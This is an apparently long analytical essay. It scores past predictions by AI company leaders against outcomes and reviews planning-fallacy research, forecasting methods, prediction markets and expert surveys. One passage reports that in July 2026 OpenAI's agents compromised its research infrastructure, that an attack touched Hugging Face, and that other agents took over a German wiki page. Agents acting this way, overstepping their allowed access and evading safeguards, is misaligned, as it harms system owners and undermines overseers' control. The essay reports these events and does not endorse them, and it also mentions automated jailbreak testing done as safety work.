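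OpenAI's phrase "under human direction" allows for an intern that needs help, so by that wording the goal was probably met on time. It probably would not have been met under a stricter test, such as completing half of all three-day tasks unaided. The classifier's results could also be too favourable, because OpenAI left out sessions with unclear outcomes, and difficult tasks may be more likely to end that way.

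### How models did in other tests

In November 2026, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six recent models on tasks from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra received an average of 65% from Epoch AI's graders, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble telling which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be cautious about letting an AI system grade AI research.

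Employees are held to a higher standard than interns, so these results don't contradict OpenAI's announcement. But they suggest that meeting the March 2028 goal will require more than the ability to do longer versions of the same tasks.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a more favourable result from a test that isolates the choice of experiments. An AI model or a human expert decided what to try and what to conclude, while the same coding agent did the work for both. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 experts on each problem. Its advantage may be smaller in ordinary research, where people also have to choose the problem.

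Anthropic's experiments suggest the same limit. In April 2026 the company gave Claude agents the weak-to-strong problem from OpenAI's Superalignment project, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% of the performance gap in a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. These agents are the closest thing so far to the automated alignment researcher that Superalignment was meant to build. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

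In another test, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asked models to suggest the next step. Its best model suggested a better step than the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time.

### Putting automated research ahead of mathematics

OpenAI's expectations about automated research have affected what it works on. Pachocki wrote that the company believed it could improve its models' mathematics with more focus, but did not prioritise this because it felt greater urgency about automated alignment research and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. His account links a belief about the near future to a research decision much more clearly than anything in the 2017 emails does.

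The decision does not show that the published dates had any effect. Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI focused on self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He based his expectation on internal results, which OpenAI would have had even without a deadline.

A company can also make such a prediction come true by working towards it. OpenAI controls how many people and GPUs it assigns to an automated researcher, but Amodei had no control over how quickly programmers at other companies adopted AI. This may partly explain why OpenAI met its date and Amodei missed his. OpenAI also gave itself 11 months, about twice as long as Amodei did, and chose a goal that its own staff could declare complete.

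### The training restrictions of summer 2026

The intern arrived on schedule, but OpenAI's security was not ready for agents that capable. On 20 July 2026, the company shut down the service that ran its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It soon restored the service with tighter restrictions. In response to the attack on Hugging Face, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, during which it tested its defences and extended its monitoring. Other research continued, and OpenAI used most of its training compute for Astra-class models in this period to test the new safeguards.

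OpenAI imposed a different restriction on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that Astra might have hacking abilities rated "critical" under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. It moved work on the model to more secure environments. The next week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the analysis, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

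The restriction may well have made work on Astra safer, as intended. It did little to slow OpenAI's research as a whole, because researchers quickly found other uses for the machines. As OpenAI itself noted, a rule meant to slow AI development would have to cover what a company does with the freed compute.

Safety planners often worry about predicted dates that prove too early, but this case shows that safety work can also fall short when the date is accurate. By October 2025, OpenAI expected to have agents doing research inside its own systems within a year. It had time to secure those systems but made major improvements only after agents had broken through their defenses. The company responded better in August because it had already written a policy for what to do when it had the evidence.

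OpenAI has a reasonable excuse for the July failure, because the goal was about useful research and the company might have expected an intern without expecting one that could attack its infrastructure. But the two abilities are closely related, since an agent that can fix research software needs access to it and a good understanding of how it works. OpenAI has since required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It was not consistently open about incidents, however. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had kept quiet about a separate one, in which other OpenAI agents seized control of a page on a German wiki.

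OpenAI's March 2028 goal is a system that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision, 18 months after the intern. OpenAI reported "strong progress", but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of its agents' work in August 2026. The company promised to slow or stop development if it could not make its systems safe enough, so it could miss the 2028 date even if its forecast of AI's abilities was right.

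### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic has made a larger forecast, that "powerful AI" would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. In the CFR interview, Amodei said such AI would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do anything a person can do on a computer, including tasks that take days, weeks or months. He was less definite about the date, giving it two, three or "maybe four years", with "maybe 70 or 80 percent confidence". Four years from the interview is March 2029, so Amodei could be right even if the company's forecast proves too early.

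By early December 2026, AI had met part of this description. According to Constantin, Patwardhan said in September that OpenAI's models had helped solve more than 100 mathematical problems that had been open for decades. AI did less well at ordinary office and research work in Epoch AI's test, and Anthropic wrote in June that Claude still lagged well behind people in choosing goals.

The length of tasks that models can complete gives a rough way to project further progress. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 could manage software tasks that take a person 12 hours, and that length was doubling about every four months. Reaching a month of full-time work, about 170 hours, would take nearly four more doublings. Counting from early 2026, models would get there around the middle of 2027, a few months after the end of Anthropic's window. Even then, the standard measure requires success only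 half the time and covers mostly software.

The deadline for Anthropic's forecast is still a few months away, but AI will probably not fit the whole description by then. If it doesn't, the forecast would still be off by much less than Sutskever's in 2017, and most of what Anthropic expected could happen within a year or two after the deadline.

In October 2025 Greenblatt worried that Anthropic would be slow to admit a missed forecast, and he wanted it to revise the forecast during 2026 if the evidence turned against it. His own median estimate for when research engineering at the leading company would be fully automated was around the start of 2032, though he thought it could plausibly happen before 2029. He argued that Anthropic has a particular duty to be accurate because its plan for reducing catastrophic risk depends partly on people trusting what it says about present and future AI.

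## Why the predictions missed and what they changed

The table compares the seven cases, with two rows each for the safety deadlines and for the dates on code and research. "Strong" means someone involved attributed a decision to the prediction. "Moderate" means the timing and motives fit but other causes fit too, and "weak" means an effect is only plausible.

| Prediction | Speaker and audience | Time allowed | Time taken | Evidence of an effect |
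|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples completely solved | Sutskever to Musk and Brockman, private | 50 days | Unsolved after nine years | None |
| Robotics completely solved | Sutskever to Musk and Brockman, private | Three years | Unsolved after nine years | Weak |
| Hardware ten times faster each year, and AGI for under $10 billion | Sutskever to Musk and Brockman, private | Four to five years for the hardware | Hardware forecast missed | Moderate, on money and company structure |
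| AI safety solved in broad strokes | Brockman to Musk, private | Three years | Unsolved after almost nine years | None |
| Control of superintelligent AI solved | Sutskever and Leike, public | Four years | Running until July 2027 | Moderate, on recruits and grants |
| Interpretability detects most model problems | Amodei, public | 20 to 32 months | Still running | Weak |
| Safeguards keep up with models, or Anthropic pauses | Anthropic, public | No date | Promise to pause dropped after 29 months | Strong, on safety work |
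| AI writes 90% of code | Amodei, public | Three to six months | Over 80% at Anthropic after 14 months, far less elsewhere | None |
| AI research intern | Altman, public | 11 months | 11 months | Moderate, on research priorities |

All four private predictions missed, and the public ones have done better so far. But the private predictions date from 2017 and 2018, so they have all had time to fail, while the deadlines for two of the public ones have not yet passed. The difference therefore doesn't show that leaders are more careful in public.

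Private statements can still help explain the misses. Sincere optimists would give the same early dates privately as publicly. Leaders who exaggerate to raise money would be more cautious when no money was at stake, and leaders who deliberately set hard targets would admit to colleagues that they expected to miss them. If the misses stand out only because people remember them, a full private record should also contain many accurate forecasts.

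The emails OpenAI released are the best private record but an imperfect test. Most were to or from Musk, the company's main donor, so the writers were under pressure even in private. There is no comparable set of emails from Anthropic.

### Optimism about one's own work

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 students when they would hand in their final-year theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had called most realistic, and about half missed even the date they had given for the case in which everything went as badly as possible.

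The students were not just trying to make a good impression. In another study, some students were told that the researchers would check their predictions for accuracy, and those students were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, students were 74% sure that they would finish a piece of academic work on time, but only 37% did.

When students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish their work, about 71% of their thoughts were plans for getting it done and only 3% were about what might go wrong. They also tended to blame their past delays on temporary causes specific to that piece of work. Sutskever reasoned similarly in a July 2017 memo, writing that all past failures in AI might have happened because computers were too slow, a problem he expected to disappear within a few years. He was partly right about the cause, but this explanation gave him a reason to disregard the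 field's long record of disappointment.

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo call this way of forecasting the inside view. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), they argue that people treat their own problem as unique and base their predictions on their plans. The alternative is the outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar projects.

Their best-known example, quoted in the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, is a team writing a school curriculum in 1976. Its members, including Kahneman, estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken, and he said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had not used this knowledge in his own estimate. The team carried on and finished about eight years later. Kahneman later conceded in McKinsey Quarterly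 that the expert's informal survey was not scientific.

The curriculum took three to five times as long as its authors expected, while the theses took 1.6 times as long. OpenAI's delays were closer to the curriculum's. The Rubik's cube took almost five times as long as Sutskever had promised, and the unproven theorem took about three times as long. This makes sense if people underestimate new kinds of work more than familiar ones.

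The emails mostly suggest that the optimism was sincere. None of them contains a later predicted date that the writer kept from Musk. In June 2017 Sutskever also admitted to Musk that a project was going badly, writing that on the rapid learning of new games "we're not where we want to be".

But the planning fallacy can't explain every miss, because it applies to a person's own work. When Buehler and colleagues asked outsiders to predict when students would finish a computer assignment, the outsiders overestimated, guessing 8.5 days on average when the students took 6.8. Sutskever's forecast of chip speeds was about other companies' work, yet it was one of his largest errors. Amodei's prediction about code also depended mostly on programmers elsewhere. Neither man was a detached observer, since his company's plans depended on the outcome. Both may also have extended a recent trend too far,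 which is another common feature of the inside view.

Team discussion can make this worse. A British Psychological Society summary of a 2005 experiment reports that people gave more optimistic time estimates in groups than alone, perhaps because they wanted to seem positive to their teammates.

### Pressure to persuade

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, thinks psychologists overlook dishonesty as a cause of wrong predictions. In *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021), he defines strategic misrepresentation as deliberately distorting information to achieve an aim such as funding, and calls it lying. He quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered, "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

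Flyvbjerg and Kahneman debated the two explanations, optimism and deception, in 2003 and eventually agreed that both were right. Optimism is almost always present, and deception matters more as the stakes and the pressure rise.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) compares railways with roads. Rail projects usually compete with each other for grants, while road builders get a block of money to divide up. In a study of 234 projects, people named deliberately slanted traffic forecasts as a main cause of error for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Competition for money is probably not the only reason for this difference, because planners also build more roads than railways and can learn from them.

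They expect the largest errors where forecasters get little feedback and gain from optimism. OpenAI met both conditions in 2017, since it had no earlier AGI projects to learn from and needed a donor's money. Sutskever wrote in the memo that funding needs would rise "lockstep with increased magnitude of results".

In September 2017, OpenAI's Sutskever and Brockman also admitted to Musk that they had held things back from him, saying "We did not speak our full truth". They meant their worries about his control of the company, not technical forecasts.

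An exchange from February 2016, however, shows that Sutskever was willing to disappoint Musk, the donor who later received his most optimistic dates. Musk wrote that he was surprised how long researchers were taking to work out how an AI could handle concepts, since it "doesn't sound super hard". Sutskever replied that concepts were only one of several unsolved problems, and that AI was also "doing pretty badly with language right now". The most likely reason for the change is that OpenAI's experiments had gone well in between and made him more optimistic.

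Brockman's claim about AI safety is harder to defend. He made it nine hours after Musk threatened to cut his own involvement to almost nothing and publicly distance himself if OpenAI didn't change. Because Brockman was under severe pressure and gave no evidence, this is the private prediction most likely to have been an exaggeration, though he may have believed it.

Even honest predictions can bring in money and people. This is a central idea in the sociology of expectations, which studies how beliefs about future technology affect what people do now. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements, so developers have to deliver what they had only said was possible. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) draws on later work by Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) to describe the next step: a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it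 more likely to come true.

OpenAI's history fits this description quite well. Its leaders persuaded investors that AGI might be near, and the investors' money paid for computers that made the models better. Predicting early dates may therefore have helped AI reach the milestones in the memo, even though it reached them years late.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology leaders create an illusion of consensus that AGI is feasible, and that this shapes research, investment and policy. In OpenAI's most important early deal, Microsoft invested without such a consensus. Kevin Scott testified that most people at the company were very sceptical.

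### Targets that nobody expects to hit

Some of the dates were targets rather than the speaker's best guess. Amodei set a 2027 target for interpretability but forecast a later date, Leike and Sutskever warned that they might fail, and OpenAI describes its research dates as goals. In these cases the leaders admitted their doubts in public, so private emails aren't needed to show them.

Sutskever's 2017 dates fit this explanation less well. If he had chosen them to make his team work faster, he would have had little reason to tell a donor that what he predicted "will" happen. Musk did want this kind of pressure, and in 2016 he asked OpenAI's leaders to give their staff "a high sense of urgency". But none of the released emails shows the leaders setting a date they expected to miss.

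A deadline can change how fast people work, but a prediction alone may not. Buehler and colleagues gave students the same computer assignment with a deadline of either one or two weeks, which they had to meet to receive course credit. The students finished after 4.3 days on average with the short deadline and 9.1 days with the long one. Asking some students to connect their past experience with the assignment led them to predict later finish times, but they finished no later than the others.

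The later predictions were less biased. Of the students who made the connection, 60% finished by the time they had predicted, compared with 29% of those who had no such help. But their average error was no smaller, because more of them overestimated how long they would take.

Companies that use one date as both a target and a forecast are likely to get a worse forecast. According to *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, paying people to predict accurately reduces the planning fallacy, while paying them to finish quickly makes it worse. Superalignment's deadline also lacked the consequences that made the students' deadlines work. Managers could refuse the team's requests for GPUs without answering for the result.

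### Whether people only remember the misses

Famous wrong predictions are often too pessimistic. The LessWrong post *Overconfident Pessimism* collects several, including Wilbur Wright's remark in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. He and his brother flew two years later. A reader objected that calling such people overconfident requires also counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. The author agreed and withdrew the accusation.

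The same objection applies to AI leaders, since people may remember their misses more than their accurate predictions, but it doesn't explain the July 2017 memo. OpenAI released the memo as evidence against Musk and had no reason to choose predictions that failed, yet every date in the visible part was too early. If selective memory were the only explanation, at least a few of those dates should have been right or too late.

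Selective memory probably hides errors by sceptics. The people at Microsoft who doubted OpenAI in 2019 underestimated what additional computing power would achieve, but they didn't publish their doubts, so nobody can score them.

### Whether safety predictions do worse

Within about nine years of the memo, AI had won programming contests, solved a long-standing mathematical problem and held convincing conversations. Adversarial examples and AI safety remain unsolved after about as long. This suggests leaders make larger errors about safety and robustness than about capabilities.

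One possible reason is that a capability needs only one success, while a defence must hold against every attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and there are 500 independent attempts. The probability of at least one success is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

That makes success nearly certain for a team trying to prove a theorem, but a team defending a model against 500 attacks would stop them all only 0.7% of the time. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which makes the defender's position worse, although defenders can fix the weaknesses they find.

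Robotics is a good test of this argument because it is a capability that has also taken longer than predicted. OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's cube, but a household robot has to succeed nearly every time, in places its makers have never seen. A defence has to be similarly reliable, although nobody is trying to make the robot fail. The more useful distinction may therefore be between doing something once and doing it reliably everywhere.

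Sutskever's wording supports this. He used the word "completely" in only two of his predictions, the ones about adversarial examples and robotics, and neither has come true. His predictions about theorems, contests and chatbots didn't include that word, and all three have come true.

Programming contests are a partial counterexample. Sutskever expected AI to win them consistently, which is harder than winning once, and this came true within a few months of the first major theorem. But contests have clear rules, and a computer can check the answers. Kitchen tasks lack these limits, as does defending a chatbot against attackers who can type anything.

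Zaremba blamed a problem specific to robotics, the lack of real-world data. This would have slowed the work even if OpenAI had set a lower standard, so the case is consistent with the argument about reliability but can't prove it.

Another possible explanation is that some problems need new ideas, which are hard to predict. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, quoted in *Overconfident Pessimism*, argued in 2012 that "grind", or steady work by many people, is fairly predictable, while "insight" is not. They gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, since nobody could say when it would be solved. AI systems have since turned some problems that seemed to need human insight into ones that more computing power helps solve, but researchers haven't yet found a way to do this for robustness or alignment.

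Safety teams may also be slower because they get less money and equipment, as Superalignment did. The comparison rests on very few cases, and at least one safety forecast, Anthropic's estimate of when its ASL-3 requirements would become binding, was fairly accurate.

### Decisions that would have happened anyway

To judge whether a prediction mattered, we can ask what the organisation would have done if its leaders had expected a later date. The order of events gives part of the answer, because a prediction can't have caused an earlier decision.

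By this test, Sutskever's hardware forecast mostly justified a decision that was already under way, since he had asked for ten times as many GPUs a month earlier. If he had expected chips to improve slowly, OpenAI would have needed even more of them. In 2024, OpenAI used the prediction as a justification again, quoting the $10 billion figure to support its claim that it had realised early that it would need billions of dollars.

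Work on the robot hand also began before the memo. OpenAI would probably have built the hand even if Sutskever had expected robotics to take twenty years, because Brockman wanted an impressive demonstration for fundraising. With a longer forecast, though, the company might have collected real-world data first or stopped sooner.

For three other predictions, a later date would probably have changed very little. The memo included no request for money or staff to work on adversarial examples, and Brockman's safety claim was one line in a plan to expand the whole company. Anthropic would have used Claude to write its code whether or not Amodei expected the share to reach 90% within six months, because the company benefited from every increase.

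### Predictions that moved people and money

The belief that AGI might arrive within ten years is the strongest candidate for a prediction that changed OpenAI's early course. Brockman reported that people who accepted it were keen to invest. If he and Sutskever had predicted forty years, many would surely have lost interest, and OpenAI might have stayed a much smaller nonprofit. But it could probably have raised money with a prediction of fifteen years, so the effect came from the belief that AGI was fairly near, not from any exact date. It is unclear how much these people invested.

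Superalignment's deadline probably persuaded some outside experts to change fields. With a ten-year schedule, Leike's existing group would have carried on, but OpenAI would have had a weaker case for asking those experts to switch at once. The deadline had much less effect on computing power.

The expected date for powerful AI mattered most for interpretability work, and it probably determined Amodei's 2027 target. If Anthropic had expected powerful AI in the 2040s, its interpretability team could have spent many more years trying to explain models completely, though it might eventually have changed course anyway because that aim was so difficult.

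OpenAI's expectations about automated research affected its priorities in a similar way. If the company had expected to automate research in the 2030s, it might well have put more effort into improving its models' mathematical ability, unless it still saw automated research as the only way to stay at the frontier.

Anthropic's scaling policy, which made a commitment but set no date, had the clearest effect on safety work. Karnofsky credits the policy's public goal for much of the work on blocking jailbreaks. If Anthropic had expected dangerous models to be ten years away, its staff would have had little reason to prioritize this work in 2023, and the filters would probably not have been ready by May 2025.

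## Ways to record, score and correct predictions

Sutskever gave no probabilities in the July 2017 memo, so nobody can measure exactly how overconfident he was. Serious forecasters usually do give probabilities, and many check their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] ÷ n.

Here p is the forecaster's probability for an event, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and n is the number of forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

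Suppose Sutskever had given 90% to each of his four three-year predictions, and a generous judge accepted GPT-3 as a convincing chatbot. The three misses would add 0.9² = 0.81 each and the success 0.1² = 0.01, so his Brier score would be 2.44 ÷ 4 = 0.61. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25. The 90% is illustrative, because "should" could as easily mean 60%, which would give a score of 0.31.

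Under this formula, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by announcing the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes 60% but announces 90% has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, compared with 0.24 for announcing 60%. But on a yes-or-no question, a prediction gets the same score whether the theorem arrives a month late or six years late. Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving a probability for each of several dates.

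### Forecasts with probabilities and rules for judging them

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who later worked at OpenAI, scored his own forecasts for 2017 in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018). He reported a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than he would have got by assigning 50% to every forecast. His average confidence was about 70%, and seven of the 11 forecasts he could score (64%) came true.

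His predictions were better when he extrapolated a measured trend, such as AI scores on Atari games, than when he relied on a few optimistic experts or a general feeling that a field was "hot". For example, he gave a 60% chance that speech recognition would be essentially solved by the end of the year, partly because one specialist had been optimistic about it. A donor who relies on a lab leader's predicted date is likewise trusting an expert who may be too optimistic.

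Brundage had also written down how he would settle most of the questions. He gave a 60% chance that deep learning would make progress at the video game StarCraft, and said he expected one of the three best programs in an annual contest to use it. None of the top three did, though the fourth-place program did, so he marked himself wrong. For the vaguer questions, he asked two outside researchers for their opinions.

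Rodney Brooks gives his predictions dates instead of probabilities. In January 2018 he published lists of events that would happen "no earlier than" a certain year, "by" a certain year, or not in his lifetime, and he promised to review them every January until 2050. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he reviewed them again in mid-2026 and settled several early. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large American cities before 2028. He now counts taxis that get help from remote staff, which makes his prediction easier to prove wrong. He still expects to be right, because Waymo was aiming for only ten cities in 2026.

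A "no earlier than" date suits a sceptic, since it can't fail if the event never happens. Brooks also made a riskier prediction, that a major city would ban human drivers from part of its streets by 2031, and he admits that it is in grave danger of failing. He is less strict with himself when a technology arrives early but in a weaker form than its promoters promised, because he still claims to have been accurate.

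The best evidence for scoring predictions is that accurate forecasters stayed accurate over several years in research cited by *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The research studied "superforecasters", most of whom were in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament funded by an American intelligence agency. Scores can therefore help an organisation decide whose forecasts to trust, at least on the short-term political questions in that tournament.

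### Starting from the record of similar projects

Reference-class forecasting turns Kahneman's outside view into a procedure. A planner picks a group of similar finished projects, works out how far each one overran, and adjusts the new estimate to match. Britain's transport ministry adopted such figures from Flyvbjerg in 2004. Railway planners had to add 40% to their estimate for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

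We can apply the method to OpenAI's predicted date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. According to Fortune, this system would set its own research questions. Six earlier OpenAI predictions have come true. Dividing the time each one took by the time its author allowed gives 1 for the research intern, 1.8 for chatbots, 2 for the Dota bot, 2.9 for the theorem, 3 for programming contests and 4.7 for the Rubik's cube, with a median of about 2.5. Altman gave the March 2028 date 29 months in advance, so the median ratio would move it to autumn 2031 and the highest to early 2037.

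This estimate is weak. Five of the six predictions come from two emails that Sutskever sent a month apart. Predictions that are still unmet, such as household robots, have no ratio yet, so the true delays are longer. But AI now speeds up AI research, and OpenAI's most recent date was correct. A forecaster who used only that date would leave March 2028 unchanged. AI forecasters also have to argue about which few cases are similar, while railway planners can compare hundreds of finished projects.

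### Predicting a large model from small ones

Forecasts can be very accurate when they extend a trend that researchers have measured carefully. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how the company predicted the model's performance before it finished training. It trained much smaller models in the same way, measured how badly each one predicted text, and fitted the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

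where L is the error, C is the compute used in training, and a, b and c are constants that come from the small models. The exponent b is negative, so the error falls as compute rises, but never below c. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet the curve predicted GPT-4's final error accurately. OpenAI also came close on most of a set of programming problems, using models with up to a thousandth of the compute.

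The method helps a company decide whether an expensive training run is worthwhile. It predicts performance from a given amount of compute, but not when the company will have that much. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Dangerous abilities have been a particular problem, and in 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold safety margin from its scaling policy because it could not confidently estimate such a margin. The company relied on rough predictions instead and thought it might need numerical ones later.

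### Anthropic's graded safety goals

Since February 2026, Anthropic has reported its own progress on the dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes them as public goals that it will openly grade, not as "hard commitments". Anthropic (2026) hopes that announcing them will create a "forcing function", pressure that gets different departments to work together. It believes its scaling policy had this effect on the work on its ASL-3 safeguards.

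The results below are from Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) and the roadmap's list of updates.

| Goal | Stated confidence | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | High | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | High | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Publish policy proposals | None given | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met on 8 July |
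| Study an extremely secure research environment | None given | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | None given | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside testers | Moderate | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | Moderate to high | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |

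The jailbreak goal is the clearest success. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its biological weapons filters and compared it with people who had tried to break the same filters for rewards. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 cases and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the people had taken weeks or months.

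The goal on the constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, went less well. Anthropic tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It also stopped a routine check of training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. When Anthropic retired the goal in October, the roadmap had no dated goal left under alignment.

Anthropic's stated confidence fits these results. The company met both high-confidence goals on time or within about a day, and one of the two moderate-confidence goals. But four goals are far too few to establish calibration, and "moderate" could mean 50% or 75%. Stating probabilities would take little effort and would make it possible to score the next set of goals.

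It is harder to tell whether the roadmap makes anyone work faster. Anthropic postponed the study of a secure research environment by four and a half months so that staff could work on more urgent security improvements, and published the reason. This may well have been the right choice, but it shows that the date was not binding. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that aspirational goals make sense alongside firm commitments, but that the new policy has no firm ones.

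### Prediction markets inside companies

A company can also let its employees bet on whether it will meet its deadlines. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. Employees who know that a project is running late have a reason to sell, and if trading is anonymous they can do so without openly contradicting their manager.

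Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied internal prediction markets at Google, Ford and a third firm in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015). The markets' forecasts had an average squared error up to 25% lower than those of the firms' own experts. At Google, prices were too optimistic about the company's prospects, though such errors generally shrank as traders gained experience. A market inside an AI company could have the same bias if employees share their leaders' hopes. Bets on safety deadlines would also need care, since an employee who bets that a deadline will be missed profits from a delay.

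### How outside forecasters did

Relying on outsiders instead of company leaders could replace predictions that are too early with predictions that are too late. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach 32 milestones. According to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, their median date for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066. If the unit distance result of May 2026 counts, their median was 40 years too late, while Sutskever's prediction was only about six years too early.

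By 2023, the 2016 survey looked well balanced overall, with six milestones reached earlier than the median date and six later. Grace repeated it in the summer of 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and those predictions were much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than predicted and none came later. The scientists had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Some had already happened before the survey. The median date for winning at top-level poker was 2027, though an AI system had done it in 2019. Alexander suspects that many people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked.

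Forecasters with good track records did no better on mathematics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament on threats to humanity in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part from June to October 2022. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. On that one question, their Brier scores were 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, both worse than Sutskever's hypothetical 0.61.

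The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers all 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology, such as cheap hydrogen. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the formula either.

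In a later survey by the newsletter AI Digest, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most worked in AI or had studied it, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI helped analyse the results.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench, where 1 is a human expert) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
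| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

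These forecasters were close on most of the tests, but they underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because of an outdated starting figure. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological, chemical and similar risks to "high", which it did. A safety team that relied on this forecast could have prepared too late.

Murphy and colleagues recruited a more senior panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, who answer new questions every month. In 2025 the panel expected much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies, who were predicting human-level AI or better between 2026 and 2029. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Liu records that a mathematician at Anthropic proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis,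 with Claude in November 2026. The median expert had thought such a result more likely than not, but a quarter of the panel had put the chance below 30%.

The panel's forecasts have continued to fall behind events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Participants predicted the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. The same experts thought that if most of the panel ever agreed AGI existed, it would be around 2050.

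Some outsiders have overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depicts AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the measurable parts of the scenario was about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, the scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but they reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than predicted.

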